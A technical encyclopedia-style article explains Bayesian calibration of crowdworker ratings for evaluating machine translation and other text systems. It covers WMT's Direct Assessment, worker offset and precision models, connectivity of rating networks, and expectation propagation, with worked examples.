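# Bayesian calibration of crowdworker ratings in the human evaluation of language systems

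## What crowdworkers' ratings contain besides quality

Bayesian calibration of crowdworker ratings is a statistical method for comparing programs that produce text, such as translators, summarisers and chatbots. People score the programs' output, and the method estimates how good each text is and, at the same time, how generous and consistent each scorer is. Many of the scorers are crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2018) presents a compact model of this kind for machine translation.

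Calibration here means correcting scores for differences between the people who gave them. Statisticians also use the word in a different sense, for how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies (for example, whether it rains on 70 percent of the days when a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain).

### Why people still rate text

Software can also score text, and more cheaply, but it makes mistakes that readers catch. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly competition between translation systems, and in 2025 its organisers ranked the entries using both automatic metrics and human readers. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that an entry named Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the automatic metrics in all but one language pair. Human readers mostly preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached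 their top group in 14 of 16 pairs. The gap was widest for English into Egyptian Arabic, where readers gave Shy-hunyuan-MT an average of 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 an average of 77.0. One likely cause is that the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had used similar metrics to train it. Another is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, which a metric with no information about the target language would probably miss.

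Human scores therefore remain the standard, but they are expensive. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, call the cost a key bottleneck. Researchers save money by collecting few ratings per text, so each text's score depends heavily on which workers happened to rate it.

### The rating table

An item is one text that someone rates, such as a translation, a summary or a conversation. A system is the program that produced it. A worker is anyone who rates items, including professional translators. Rating scales vary. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on stories, puns and similar text and found that 24 used a five-point scale. The papers most often used 100 items and three workers per item.

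The ratings form a table with a row for each item and a column for each worker. Most cells are empty because no worker rates every item. The Turkish-to-English data that Mathur and colleagues used covers 560 translations and 256 workers, so its table has 143,360 cells. Fifteen ratings per translation would fill about 6 percent of them.

Missing ratings do little harm when items are assigned to workers at random and there are plenty of ratings. They can distort the comparison between systems when one system's items go mostly to strict workers, or when one system gets only the difficult texts. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues correct for differences in text difficulty. They model each score as the sum of a system's quality, a source text's difficulty and random noise, with no term for the worker. They estimate quality and difficulty from the available ratings, predict the missing ones, and then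 average each system's scores over the same texts.

### Four ingredients of a score

The table below shows why such a term might be needed. Its data are invented, so it can include a column for latent quality, the true quality of an item, which nobody observes in real data. System A produced items A1 to A4, and system B produced B1 to B4.

| Item | Latent quality | Ida | Jon | Kim | Lev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
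| A1 | 69 | 49 | | | 46 |
| A2 | 63 | 43 | | 49 | |
| A3 | 63 | 43 | | | 74 |
| A4 | 85 | | 99 | 57 | |
| B1 | 45 | 25 | | 43 | |
| B2 | 61 | | 75 | | 62 |
| B3 | 67 | | 81 | 51 | |
| B4 | 67 | | 81 | | 58 |

Ida's scores follow latent quality perfectly but are always 20 points too low. Jon's follow it just as well but are always 14 points too high. A worker's offset, which other authors call bias or severity, is the average difference between the worker's scores and latent quality. Kim uses only a narrow part of the scale. The four items in Kim's column range from 45 to 85 in latent quality, but Kim scores them between 43 and 57, and adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct this. Lev's scores contain random error, missing latent quality by −23, +11, +1 and −9 with no pattern that could be subtracted.

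Every score combines all of these influences, and the analyst sees only the total. WMT's 2022 campaign makes the differences between workers unusually clear, because in six language pairs the organisers had every worker score the same set of up to 100 items. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared the results for English into Japanese. One worker never went below 52, while most of the others gave some scores under 25. Another gave nearly all their scores in three narrow bands near the slider's tick marks: just under 100, the high sixties and the low thirties. The most extreme worker gave all 100 scores between 83 and 87. Translation quality cannot explain these differences, because every worker read the same sentences in the same order.

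Workers also sometimes give the same item different scores. Some items appeared twice in the 2022 sets. For most workers, the median gap between the two scores was at most 5 points, but for some it was as large as 29. These figures are rough because each worker had only five to seven repeats. The causes Knowles and Lo list are a touchy slider, haste, fatigue, and sentences that cannot be judged without more context. They also point out that some disagreement is not error, since a phrase that is wrong in one dialect may be right in another.

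Some workers on Mechanical Turk also barely read what they rated. Karpinska and colleagues asked workers there to rate short stories, some written by people and others by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. On average across the experiments, about 42 percent of the ratings came from workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. Workers who saw only one kind of story gave both kinds similar average ratings. Those who saw the two side by side rated the human stories higher, and English teachers could tell the difference too. When the researchers ran an identical task on human stories on three different days, with new workers each time, the average rating for relevance was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. GPT-2 is very weak by present standards, but the side-by-side result is still useful because it shows that workers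 with nothing to compare against each invent a different scale.

### Direct Assessment and its two averages

WMT tried Direct Assessment in 2016, adopted it in 2017 and used it for several years. In its original form, the worker sees a translation next to a human expert's reference translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how adequately the translation expresses the reference's meaning. Previously, workers had ranked the outputs of five systems against one another. Scoring one text at a time takes one judgement per system instead of one per pair of systems, and it lowers the risk that a neighbouring translation influences the score.

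Mechanical Turk workers rated the items in batches of 100. Each batch had 70 system translations and 30 control items, whose known relation to other items let the organisers test the worker. The organisers discarded the scores of workers who failed and averaged the rest.

The simplest average is the raw mean, the sum of a system's scores divided by their number. In the invented table, system A's eight scores add up to 460 and system B's to 476, giving raw means of 57.5 and 59.5. B comes out two points ahead, although A's translations are truly ten points better on average (70 against 60), because strict Ida scored three of A's items and lenient Jon scored three of B's.

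WMT's remedy was the standardised score, or z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the score, m is the mean of that worker's own scores and s is their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Ida's four scores have a mean of 40. They differ from it by 9, 3, 3 and −15, and the squares of those differences average 81, so s is 9. Ida's 49 for A1 becomes 9/9 = +1.00, and the 25 for B1 becomes −15/9 = −1.67. Standardising the other three columns the same way gives system A a mean of +0.57 and system B a mean of −0.57, which corrects their order.

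Standardising works here because it gives every worker a mean of zero, which removes differences in leniency, and a standard deviation of one, which removes differences in spread. Kim gave A4 a 57 and Jon gave it a 99, but their standardised scores are close, at +1.40 and +1.67.

The same step also removes any real difference in quality between the workers' items. The average latent quality is 60 for Ida's items and 70 for Jon's, yet both sets of scores now average zero. As a result, A2, with a latent quality of 63, gets +0.33 from Ida, while the better B4, at 67, gets −0.33 from Jon. This matters less in a large campaign that assigns items at random, because each worker's items have about the same average quality.

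Standardising sets each worker's zero point at the average of the scores that worker gave, which matters a lot when groups of workers see different systems. Mathur and colleagues give an example from a 2017 WMT task on training translation systems with limited memory. The organisers had one baseline, trained with 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, evaluated separately from the 8-gigabyte baseline and the other entries. The smaller baseline came out slightly ahead on raw scores, possibly by chance, but significantly ahead on standardised scores, which nobody expected. A difference in the workers' zero points could produce such a result.

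Standardising also leaves the shape of a worker's scores unchanged, as Knowles and Lo observe. If a worker gave mostly extreme scores, the standardised scores are mostly extreme too. For the worker who stayed between 83 and 87, the published counts imply a standard deviation of about 0.78, so moving the slider by one point, perhaps six pixels on the screen, shifts the standardised score by almost 1.3.

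The other is reliability. Lev's standardised scores count as much as Ida's. Their scores average −0.20 for A1, the second-best translation in the table, and +0.87 for the weaker A3. Errors like Lev's tend to cancel in a system's mean over hundreds of items. For a single translation they cancel only if many people rate it, and researchers who wanted dependable scores for single translations settled on about fifteen ratings each.

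### How WMT collects ratings now

WMT no longer takes its official scores from crowdworkers using a bare slider. In 2025 the organisers relied mostly on professionals, who marked each minor or major error in a translation and then scored it from 0 to 100, under a protocol called Error Span Annotation. Two language pairs used a related scheme that computes the score from the marked errors. Each segment received two annotations, and every worker in a language also completed one common control task, which Kocmi and colleagues included so that researchers could model bias and reliability. The official score was nevertheless the plain average of the segment scores, and their account of the ranking has no standardising step. For its 2026 campaign, WMT switched to contrastive evaluation, in which a worker sees several translations of one document together, and planned to sample weaker systems less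 and less as the campaign went on (WMT, 2026). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), who developed the protocol in *Contrastive ESA*, rank systems by simple averages and consider it an advantage that the scores need no later correction. Even so, two professionals scoring the same translation in their main experiment differed by 17 to 20 points on average. According to *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 data holds 102,060 annotation items from 383 workers on 48 systems, but the release does not state how the official score combines them. The choice affects the ranking, since Kanojia, Lo and colleagues' own entry comes thirteenth of 44 when scores are averaged over segments and twentieth when they are averaged within documents first.

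### The probability behind calibration

A Bayesian model uses explicit assumptions about how a score is produced, instead of the fixed procedure of standardising. A few terms from probability are enough to state these assumptions.

The normal distribution is the bell curve. Its mean sets the centre and its variance, the square of the standard deviation, sets the width. About two thirds of the values fall within one standard deviation of the mean. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a worker whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points has a variance of 100 and a precision of 0.01. Doubling the standard deviation to 20 cuts the precision to a quarter, 0.0025. High precision means that a worker's scores follow latent quality closely, whatever the offset, so a worker can be both strict and precise, as Ida is.

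Precision can never be negative, so the gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, describes it better than a bell curve, which includes negative ones. The gamma distribution has two parameters, shape and rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. With suitable parameters, it puts most workers at moderate precision and has a long tail for the exceptionally careful.

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before the ratings come in. The likelihood measures how probable the observed ratings would be for each possible value of that quantity. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, which is the distribution after taking the ratings into account.

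Suppose the prior for a translation's latent quality is normal, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A worker with no offset then scores the translation at 80. For normal distributions the calculation is short: precisions add up, and the posterior mean is the average of 60 and 80, weighted by precision. If the worker's errors have a standard deviation of 10, both precisions are 0.01 and the posterior mean lies halfway, at 70. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20, the posterior mean is

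(0.01 × 60 + 0.0025 × 80) / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 64

The same rating of 80 moves the estimate by ten points if it comes from the careful worker and by four if it comes from the erratic one. The posterior standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, is about 7.1 points with the careful worker and 8.9 with the erratic one.

This example takes the worker's offset and precision as known. In a real campaign nobody knows them beforehand, so the analyst has to give them priors and estimate them together with the translations' quality from the same sparse table of ratings.

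## A model with an offset and a precision for every worker

Mathur and colleagues first standardise the scores across all workers together instead of worker by worker, subtracting one mean from every score in the dataset and dividing by one standard deviation. In the invented table above, the sixteen scores have a mean of 58.5 and a standard deviation of 18.4, so Ida's 49 for A1 becomes −0.52 and Jon's 99 for A4 becomes +2.20. Ida's scores now average −1.01 and Jon's +1.39. Only the unit of measurement has changed, so the difference between a strict and a lenient worker is still in the data.

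### The model line by line

The model describes how a score arises. Below, i is an item, j is a worker, and N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

| Quantity | Symbol | Distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Latent quality of item i | μ_i | N(0, 1) |
| Offset of worker j | β_j | N(0, 1) |
| Precision of worker j | τ_j | Gamma with shape 2 and rate 1 |
| Score that worker j gives item i | r_ij | N(μ_i + β_j, 1/τ_j) |

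The prior for quality places about two thirds of the translations within one unit of the average and 95 percent within two. The same prior applies to every translation, whichever system produced it.

The prior for offsets has the same shape. Under it, strict and lenient workers are equally common, and a worker whose scores are all one standard deviation too high is not unusual.

The gamma prior gives precision a mean of 2, which corresponds to an error standard deviation of about 0.7. It puts roughly 3 percent of workers below a precision of 0.25 (a standard deviation above 2) and 9 percent above 4 (a standard deviation below 0.5). Mathur and colleagues chose the shape and rate after looking at worker precisions in a separate Czech-to-English dataset.

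Together these priors are loose. They imply that scores have a variance of 3 (1 from quality, 1 from offsets and an average of 1 from errors), whereas the standardised scores have a variance of 1. Loose priors let the ratings dominate the estimates, but they help less where ratings are scarce.

Other datasets may need other values. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* (Zarkoob, d'Eon and colleagues, 2022) fitted a similar model to the marks that students gave one another in four runs of a university class, and chose the priors that best predicted held-out marks. The best standard deviation for the offsets was 0.1 marks in some runs and 1 mark in others, on a scale from 0 to 5.

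In the last line of the table, a score is centred on the item's quality plus the worker's offset, and scatters with the worker's own variance. A single number for expertise could not replace these two parameters. The imaginary annotators in *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018) include one who is right on average but scatters widely, and another who, like Ida, is steady but always off in the same direction. Both might get the same poor rating on a single scale, although the steady annotator's scores become very useful once the offset is subtracted.

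In their 2018 paper, Mathur and colleagues leave the offset β_j out of the formula for the likelihood of the whole dataset, so the mean of each score is μ_i alone. This is almost certainly a slip, since their definition of the model and their diagram both include the offset, and they report the offsets they inferred. Anyone who programs the formula as printed will get a model in which the ratings carry no information about offsets.

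The idea is older than its use in translation. R. A. Fisher analysed crop trials by modelling each result as the sum of a value, a bias and an error. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech, Do and colleagues, 2013) added a precision for each grader and the same families of priors, and applied the model to 63,199 marks that students in two online courses had given one another.

### From scores to an estimate of quality

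Suppose that the analyst already knows every worker's offset and precision. Subtracting the offset from a score leaves r_ij − β_j, a noisy reading of μ_i with precision τ_j. Multiplying the prior for μ_i by the likelihood of all these readings gives a posterior proportional to

exp( −½ [ μ_i² + Σ τ_j (r_ij − β_j − μ_i)² ] )

where Σ adds up over the workers who rated item i. Workers who did not rate it contribute nothing, so empty cells in the rating table need no special treatment. Multiplying out the squares turns the bracket into

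(1 + Σ τ_j) μ_i² − 2 μ_i Σ τ_j (r_ij − β_j) + terms without μ_i

This is the pattern of a normal distribution. Its precision is the factor in front of μ_i², and its mean is

estimate of μ_i = Σ τ_j (r_ij − β_j) / (1 + Σ τ_j)

The standard deviation is 1 / √(1 + Σ τ_j), so each additional rating reduces it, and a more precise worker's rating reduces it more.

The 1 in the denominator is the precision of the prior. It has the same effect as an extra worker with a precision of 1 who gives every item a zero, the overall mean. This pull towards the mean is called shrinkage, and it weakens as other evidence increases. Shrinkage is why the erratic worker's 80 in the earlier example moved the estimate only from 60 to 64. This is sensible for a single item, because an extreme score from an erratic worker is more likely to be an error than a sign of an extraordinary translation.

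WMT's mean of standardised scores is a special case of this formula. Replace each r_ij with the worker's z-score, s_ij. Then set every offset to zero, give all workers the same precision τ, and drop the prior, which removes the 1. With n ratings the formula becomes

Σ τ s_ij / (n τ) = Σ s_ij / n

which is the plain average. Mathur and colleagues accordingly describe Direct Assessment as the maximum likelihood estimate of a simplified version of their model, meaning the value of quality that makes the observed scores most probable. Keeping the prior would multiply each average by nτ / (1 + nτ). That changes the order of two items only if they have different numbers of ratings.

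Dropping the prior but keeping the offsets and precisions gives a formula that Li, Bampis and colleagues derived for video quality ratings in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (2020). The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards, has adopted their method, which is listed in its *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) as the "bias-subtracted consistency-weighted" mean opinion score.

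### Three workers and two items

A small example shows the formula at work. Three workers rate the same two items, and the analyst knows their precisions and offsets.

| Worker | Precision | Offset | Item 1: score | Item 1: score less offset | Item 2: score | Item 2: score less offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

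The raw mean is −0.17 for item 1 and 0.60 for item 2, so item 2 seems clearly better. The calibrated means are

item 1: (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1.0)) / (1 + 5.25) = 1.75 / 6.25 = 0.28

item 2: (4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.3) / (1 + 5.25) = 1.125 / 6.25 = 0.18

Item 1 now ranks above item 2, but by only 0.10. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√6.25 = 0.4, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.57, and the probability that item 1 is better is only 57 percent. Calibration has mostly removed an unjustified lead for item 2.

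The reversal comes entirely from the precisions. B and C both preferred item 2 and only A preferred item 1, but A carries 64 percent of the total weight, against 16 percent for B, 4 percent for C and 16 percent for the prior. The offsets had no effect because all three workers rated both items, so each offset shifts both scores equally and cancels out of the comparison. Subtracting the offsets and averaging the scores with equal weights gives −0.17 and 0.60 again. Offsets matter when different workers rate different items, as they do in nearly every crowdsourced evaluation.

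### Learning precision without an answer key

In practice the analyst has to estimate the precisions from the ratings. Piech and colleagues call this a "chicken and egg problem", because estimating quality requires knowing the workers' offsets and precisions, which in turn requires knowing the quality.

Li and colleagues estimate item quality, worker offsets and worker inconsistency iteratively. Their procedure starts with the mean score of each item and takes each worker's average distance from those means as the offset. Subtracting both from the scores leaves residuals for every worker, and their standard deviation measures how inconsistent the worker is. The procedure then recomputes each item's quality as a weighted average, using one divided by the squared inconsistency as the weight, updates the offsets, and repeats these steps until the quality estimates stop changing. Mathur and colleagues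 use expectation propagation, which draws on the same information but yields a full posterior.

Agreement between workers provides that information. If workers make their errors independently, the errors partly cancel in the weighted average, so the average is usually closer to latent quality than one worker's scores are. A worker whose scores stay close to this consensus is probably close to the truth too. Anthropologists formalised this argument in 1986 as cultural consensus theory, which *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) compares to working out a test's answer key while marking the people who took it. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) applies the same logic to survey answers. It derives each respondent's competence from a table of who agrees with whom, then averages the answers, weighted by competence. *AGORA* (2026) estimates the reliability of language models as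 raters from their ratings of a few hundred items, without human labels.

For the 2018 model, the formula in the appendix by Zarkoob and colleagues shows how much a worker's residuals reveal. Given the qualities and the worker's offset, the posterior for the precision is again a gamma distribution, and its mean is

(2 + n/2) / (1 + ½ × sum of squared residuals)

where n is the number of items that the worker rated. Take the calibrated means from the example, 0.28 and 0.18, as the consensus. A's scores, less the offset, miss it by 0.22 and −0.08, B's by −0.28 and 0.22, and C's by −1.28 and 1.12. The formula gives precisions of 2.9, 2.8 and 1.2. C correctly comes last, but A and B are almost level, although A's true precision is four times B's. Two ratings cannot move the estimates far from the prior mean of 2. With 70 translations, the number in one WMT batch, and residuals of the size that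 the true precisions imply, the estimates would be 3.8, 1.0 and 0.26.

Piech and colleagues ran into this shortage of data. Their students marked only four or five submissions per assignment. In the first course, the typical error of a final mark was 7.95 percentage points when the course software took the median of four marks. A model with offsets alone brought it down to 5.42, and separate precisions only to 5.40. In simulated data, precisions made a notable difference only once students marked more than ten submissions each. (The offsets do not deserve all the credit for the first improvement, because the model also had a prior on quality and the median did not.)

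There is some evidence that precisions learned this way reflect how reliable raters are. *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions*, a tutorial for Infer.NET, the Microsoft software that Mathur and colleagues used, describes a model built for a computer science conference in 2009. The model had one precision for each level of expertise reviewers could claim, and it did not require experts to be more precise. The estimates still rose from 1.287 for an "informed outsider" to 1.462 for "knowledgeable" reviewers and 1.574 for experts. This is the expected order, but the gap is modest, with errors having a standard deviation of 0.88 for outsiders and 0.80 for experts.

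Another option is to ask assessors how precise their scores are. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) have each assessor give a range around every score that should contain the right value with a probability of two thirds, and they turn the width of that range into a precision. This works from the first rating, but it relies on assessors knowing how wrong they tend to be.

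Learning from agreement also has a weakness, because each worker's scores are part of the consensus they are compared with. In the example, A supplies most of the weight, so the consensus stays close to A's scores, A's residuals look small, and the estimate of A's precision goes up. Without priors, the estimate can rise without limit. If the estimated qualities match one worker's scores exactly, apart from the offset, the likelihood grows to infinity as that worker's error variance shrinks towards zero. The gamma prior prevents this by making very high precisions improbable. Zarkoob and colleagues checked for this problem when they set their priors, and preferred values that did not give enormous precisions to a few students. They also warn that ratings can show that one of several graders is reliable without showing which one. A method that reports only the best-fitting values will then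 often pick the wrong grader, while a full posterior still includes the other possibilities.

The whole argument also depends on independent errors. Workers who share a misunderstanding agree with one another and gain weight for it.

### Why workers must share items

Ratings determine the differences between latent qualities and between worker offsets, but not their overall level, which statisticians call an identification problem. If we add 0.5 to every latent quality and subtract 0.5 from every offset, each sum μ_i + β_j stays the same, so the observed scores are equally probable. Fair workers rating good translations can therefore produce the same data as lenient workers rating mediocre ones.

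Li and colleagues, like MacKay and colleagues, fix the level by requiring the offsets to sum to zero. In the 2018 model, the priors fix it. They favour values near zero for both qualities and offsets, and because the standardised scores average zero, both sets of estimates also average about zero. This zero point is a convention, and no one can tell from the ratings whether the entire crowd is lenient.

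The convention is harmless within a single dataset, because adding a constant to every item does not change any comparison between items. It causes problems when the dataset consists of unconnected parts. MacKay and colleagues treat the ratings as a network in which a line joins each worker to every item that worker scored. A connected network has one free constant, but a network with several unconnected parts has one for each part, so the ratings provide no basis for comparing levels between parts.

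Two workers who share no items can still be compared through other workers. Ida and Jon, from the invented table, have no items in common, but each shares two with Kim and two with Lev. On the shared items, Kim scored on average 12 points above Ida and 36 below Jon, which puts Jon 48 points above Ida. The comparison through Lev gives 14 + 18 = 32 points. The true difference between their offsets is 34. WMT's standardising would put it at 44, the difference between Ida's and Jon's average scores.

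Suppose a campaign the size of the Turkish-to-English one splits into two halves, each with 280 translations and 128 workers, and no worker rates anything in the other half. Scores average +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. The gap of 1.0 could come from the translations, the workers or any mixture of the two, and more ratings within each half would not help determine which.

The model will produce an answer anyway. Under its priors, a shift in 280 separate qualities is less probable than an equal shift in 128 separate offsets. With plentiful ratings, it therefore assigns 0.31 of the gap, which is 128 / (128 + 280), to the translations and the other 0.69 to the workers. The posterior standard deviation of that difference in quality would be about 0.07, so the difference would look highly significant even though the split comes only from the counts of workers and items. An analyst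 should check that the network is connected before reading any estimates. Even a connected network can be weak. If only one shared item joins the halves, the whole comparison depends on the errors of the few people who rated it.

Campaigns from different years are also unconnected unless the organisers link them. Mathur and colleagues propose linking them by replacing the 30 control items in each batch with items from the previous year whose quality is well established.

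### What the model leaves out

Kim's scores rise by only about 0.35 points for each point of latent quality, so Kim looks lenient on weak items and strict on strong ones. The model can't account for this because it gives each worker an offset but no slope to stretch or compress their scores. Kim and Ida happened to share weaker items than Kim and Jon did, so comparing Ida and Jon through Kim put them too far apart. Compression is common. Piech and colleagues observed that students generally marked weak submissions too high and strong ones too low.

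A missing slope also distorts precision. After the offset is subtracted, Knowles and Lo's worker who stayed between 83 and 87 gives every item practically the same value, so the residuals are just the differences in quality between the items. Their variance is below 1, since quality accounts for only part of the variance of the standardised scores. With enough items, the worker would get a precision above 1, higher than worker B's in the example, even though the scores contain almost no information. These scores would pull the quality estimates for all items towards the average, as a stronger prior would.

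*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a model that gives each respondent a shift and a scale parameter. *AGORA* defines reliability as how well a judge's ratings distinguish differences in quality, and by that definition a judge who scores everything alike is unreliable.

The 2018 model also has no term for the system. Every translation has the same prior, so the estimate for a translation with few ratings shrinks towards the mean of all systems instead of the mean of its own system. For example, two systems' translations might average +0.5 and −0.5, and the workers might have no offset and a precision of 1. With one rating per translation, every estimate would shrink by half, reducing the gap between the systems from 1.0 to 0.5. With fifteen ratings per translation, the gap would be 0.94.

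Uneven numbers of ratings are worse, because they can reverse the order of two systems. A system at +0.6 with one rating per translation is estimated at 0.30, behind a system at +0.4 with fifteen, which is estimated at 0.375. In campaigns that sample weak systems less often, shrinkage would make those systems look better than they are. Giving each system its own mean in the prior for quality would remove most of the distortion.

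The 2018 model assumes that each worker's precision is the same for all items, although some texts are harder to judge than others. Adding a parameter for this difficulty can make the model harder to fit. Zhu, Ak and colleagues report in *ZREC* that a video-rating model with an extra term for ambiguous content failed to reach a solution on one of their two datasets. The 2018 model also assumes that each worker's offset is constant over time. Piech and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between a student's estimated offsets on consecutive assignments. Each estimate came from only four or five marks, however, so the true offsets were probably steadier than the noisy estimates suggest.

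Finally, a normal distribution is unbounded, but the slider stops at 100. Jon, with an offset of +14, would have to give a translation of quality 90 a score of 104. He can only give 100, and the model treats the missing four points as error. Mathur and colleagues consider the normal distribution a reasonable approximation and suggest a truncated one, which excludes impossible scores, as a later improvement. Truncation would not fully solve the problem, because a lenient worker who rates several excellent translations gives many scores of exactly 100, and a truncated normal distribution does not produce such a cluster. To account for it, the model has to treat the recorded score as a hidden value capped at the end of the scale.

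## Computing the posterior with expectation propagation

When the qualities, offsets and precisions are all unknown, Bayes' rule still defines their posterior, but no formula gives its means and variances. Mathur and colleagues approximated the posterior with expectation propagation, a method of calculation that is separate from their model. Given the same priors and ratings, any other method would approximate the same posterior, differing only in speed and the size of its error.

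### Why no formula gives the answer

Unknown offsets alone would cause little trouble. If the analyst knew the precisions, all the qualities and offsets together would follow a normal distribution in many dimensions, and a computer could find its means and variances by solving linear equations. Unknown precisions break this pattern. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, show how this happens in a related model called the Bayesian Weighted Average, which gives each worker a precision but no offset. They remove the precisions by integration, which means averaging over all possible values in proportion to their prior probability. In the 2018 model, the same step leaves one factor for each worker:

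[ 1 + ½ Σ (r_ij − β_j − μ_i)² ]^−(2 + n/2)

Here Σ sums over the n items that worker j rated. This factor is a power of a sum of squares, so two of them can't be multiplied into a single simpler factor the way the exponentials of sums of squares in normal distributions can. The posterior for the Turkish-to-English data contains a product of 256 such factors, one for each worker. Finding the mean quality of even one translation requires an integral over 560 qualities and 256 offsets. A grid with only ten values for each would have 10^816 points.

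### The model as a network

A factor graph is a drawing of a probability formula, with a circle for each unknown, a square for each factor, and lines joining each square to the unknowns in its factor. The graph for the Turkish-to-English data has 1,072 circles, for 560 qualities, 256 offsets and 256 precisions. Each circle is joined to a square for its prior. Each rating adds a square joined to the circles for the item's quality, the worker's offset and the worker's precision. Each translation has at least fifteen usable ratings, so there are at least 8,400 rating squares.

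Control items add a few more factors. Mathur and colleagues require a deliberately damaged translation to have a lower quality than the original, and two copies of a repeated translation to have about the same quality. The "lower than" factor rules out every pair of qualities in the wrong order. Before any scores come in, for example, the original's quality minus the damaged version's has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. Ruling out negative differences leaves half of that curve, with a mean of 1.13 and a variance of 0.73. The result isn't a normal distribution, so this factor would need an approximation even if the precisions were known.

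An older method, belief propagation, works through such a network locally. For each line between a square and a circle, the computer calculates a message, a function that summarises what the factor and everything behind it imply about that unknown. Multiplying all the messages that arrive at a circle gives the posterior for that unknown. This is exact if the network has no loops, but rating networks have many. If two workers rate the same two translations, a path leads from one translation through one worker to the other translation, and back through the other worker. Evidence can travel around this loop, and the calculation then counts it more than once.

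### Minka's algorithm

*Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Minka, 2001) generalised belief propagation to factors whose exact messages are too complicated to store. The method replaces each difficult factor with a simple approximation, then improves the approximations one at a time in the context of all the others. For the rating model, the steps are as follows.

1. Give every rating an approximate factor that is flat and so carries no information. The priors are already normal or gamma and stay as they are.
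2. Multiply the priors and the approximate factors. The product is the current approximation to the posterior.
3. Pick a rating and divide its approximate factor out of the product. The remainder, which statisticians call the cavity distribution, summarises the priors and all the other ratings.
4. Multiply the cavity distribution by the rating's exact factor.
5. Replace the result with a simple distribution that has the same mean and variance, normal for qualities and offsets and gamma for precisions.
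6. Divide this simple distribution by the cavity distribution. The quotient is the rating's new approximate factor.
7. Continue with the next rating, and keep going through the data until the factors stop changing. Minka's example program stops when the changes fall below 0.0001.

Multiplying two normal densities adds their precisions, as in the earlier examples, and dividing one by the other subtracts them. The same is true of precision times mean.

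The cavity distribution shows where the approximation needs to be accurate. Winn, in *A solution*, a textbook section on rating video-game players, explains why the exact factor alone is not enough. If Jill beats Fred, the result implies only that she performed better than he did, not by how much. As a function of Jill's performance, this factor levels off instead of falling back to zero, so its mean and variance are infinite and no bell curve can match them. Multiplying the factor by the cavity distribution, which represents what the analyst already knows about Jill, makes the mean and variance finite. Dividing the cavity distribution out afterwards avoids counting that knowledge twice.

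### One score, worked through

Suppose a worker with no offset gives a translation the score r, and there are no other ratings. The priors are those of the 2018 model, N(0, 1) for the quality μ and a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1 for the precision τ. The cavity distribution for μ is then just its prior. Averaging over τ turns the rating's exact factor into

( 1 + (r − μ)² / 2 )^−5/2

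This is Student's t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a squared scale of 0.5, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails. If the precision were known to be 2, its prior mean, a score three units away from the quality would be about 8,100 times less probable than a score equal to it. Under the t distribution it is only 71 times less probable, because the worker may be careless.

Multiplying this factor by the prior and computing the mean and variance numerically gives these results:

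| | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of μ | 0.61 | 1.45 |
| Variance of μ | 0.415 | 0.842 |
| Precision of μ | 2.41 | 1.19 |
| Precision that the rating adds to the prior's 1 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of μ if τ were known to be 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

When the score is an unremarkable 1, the posterior is close to the one for a known precision of 2. A score of 3 is surprising, because under the prior only about one translation in 740 has a quality that high. The translation may be superb or the worker may have made a large error, and the posterior allows for both. Its mean therefore rises to only 1.45, compared with 2.00 for a known precision of 2, and the uncertainty hardly shrinks.

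The 0.19 measures how much certainty the rating adds. It weights the approximate factor's centre, 9.18, so combining the factor with the prior gives a mean of 0.188 × 9.18 / 1.188 = 1.45. Using 0.19 as the weight for the score of 3 in the earlier weighted average would give a mean of only 0.47. A bell curve centred at 9.18 is a poor description of a score of 3 on its own, but the factor only has to give the right mean and variance when combined with the cavity distribution. If the cavity distribution changes, the factor needs another update.

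The score is also evidence about the worker, so the software computes a separate message for τ. A score of 1 raises the mean of the worker's precision slightly, from 2 to 2.09, while a score of 3 lowers it to 1.30. If the worker has rated other translations, the updates for those translations then start from the lower precision and give the worker's scores less weight too.

An unknown offset β further reduces the information each rating gives about μ. The score measures the sum μ + β, so uncertainty about β adds to the variance of the message to μ. If the approximate factor for the sum has a variance of 0.7 and the current variance of β is 0.1, the message to μ has a variance of 0.8.

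### Why one pass is not enough

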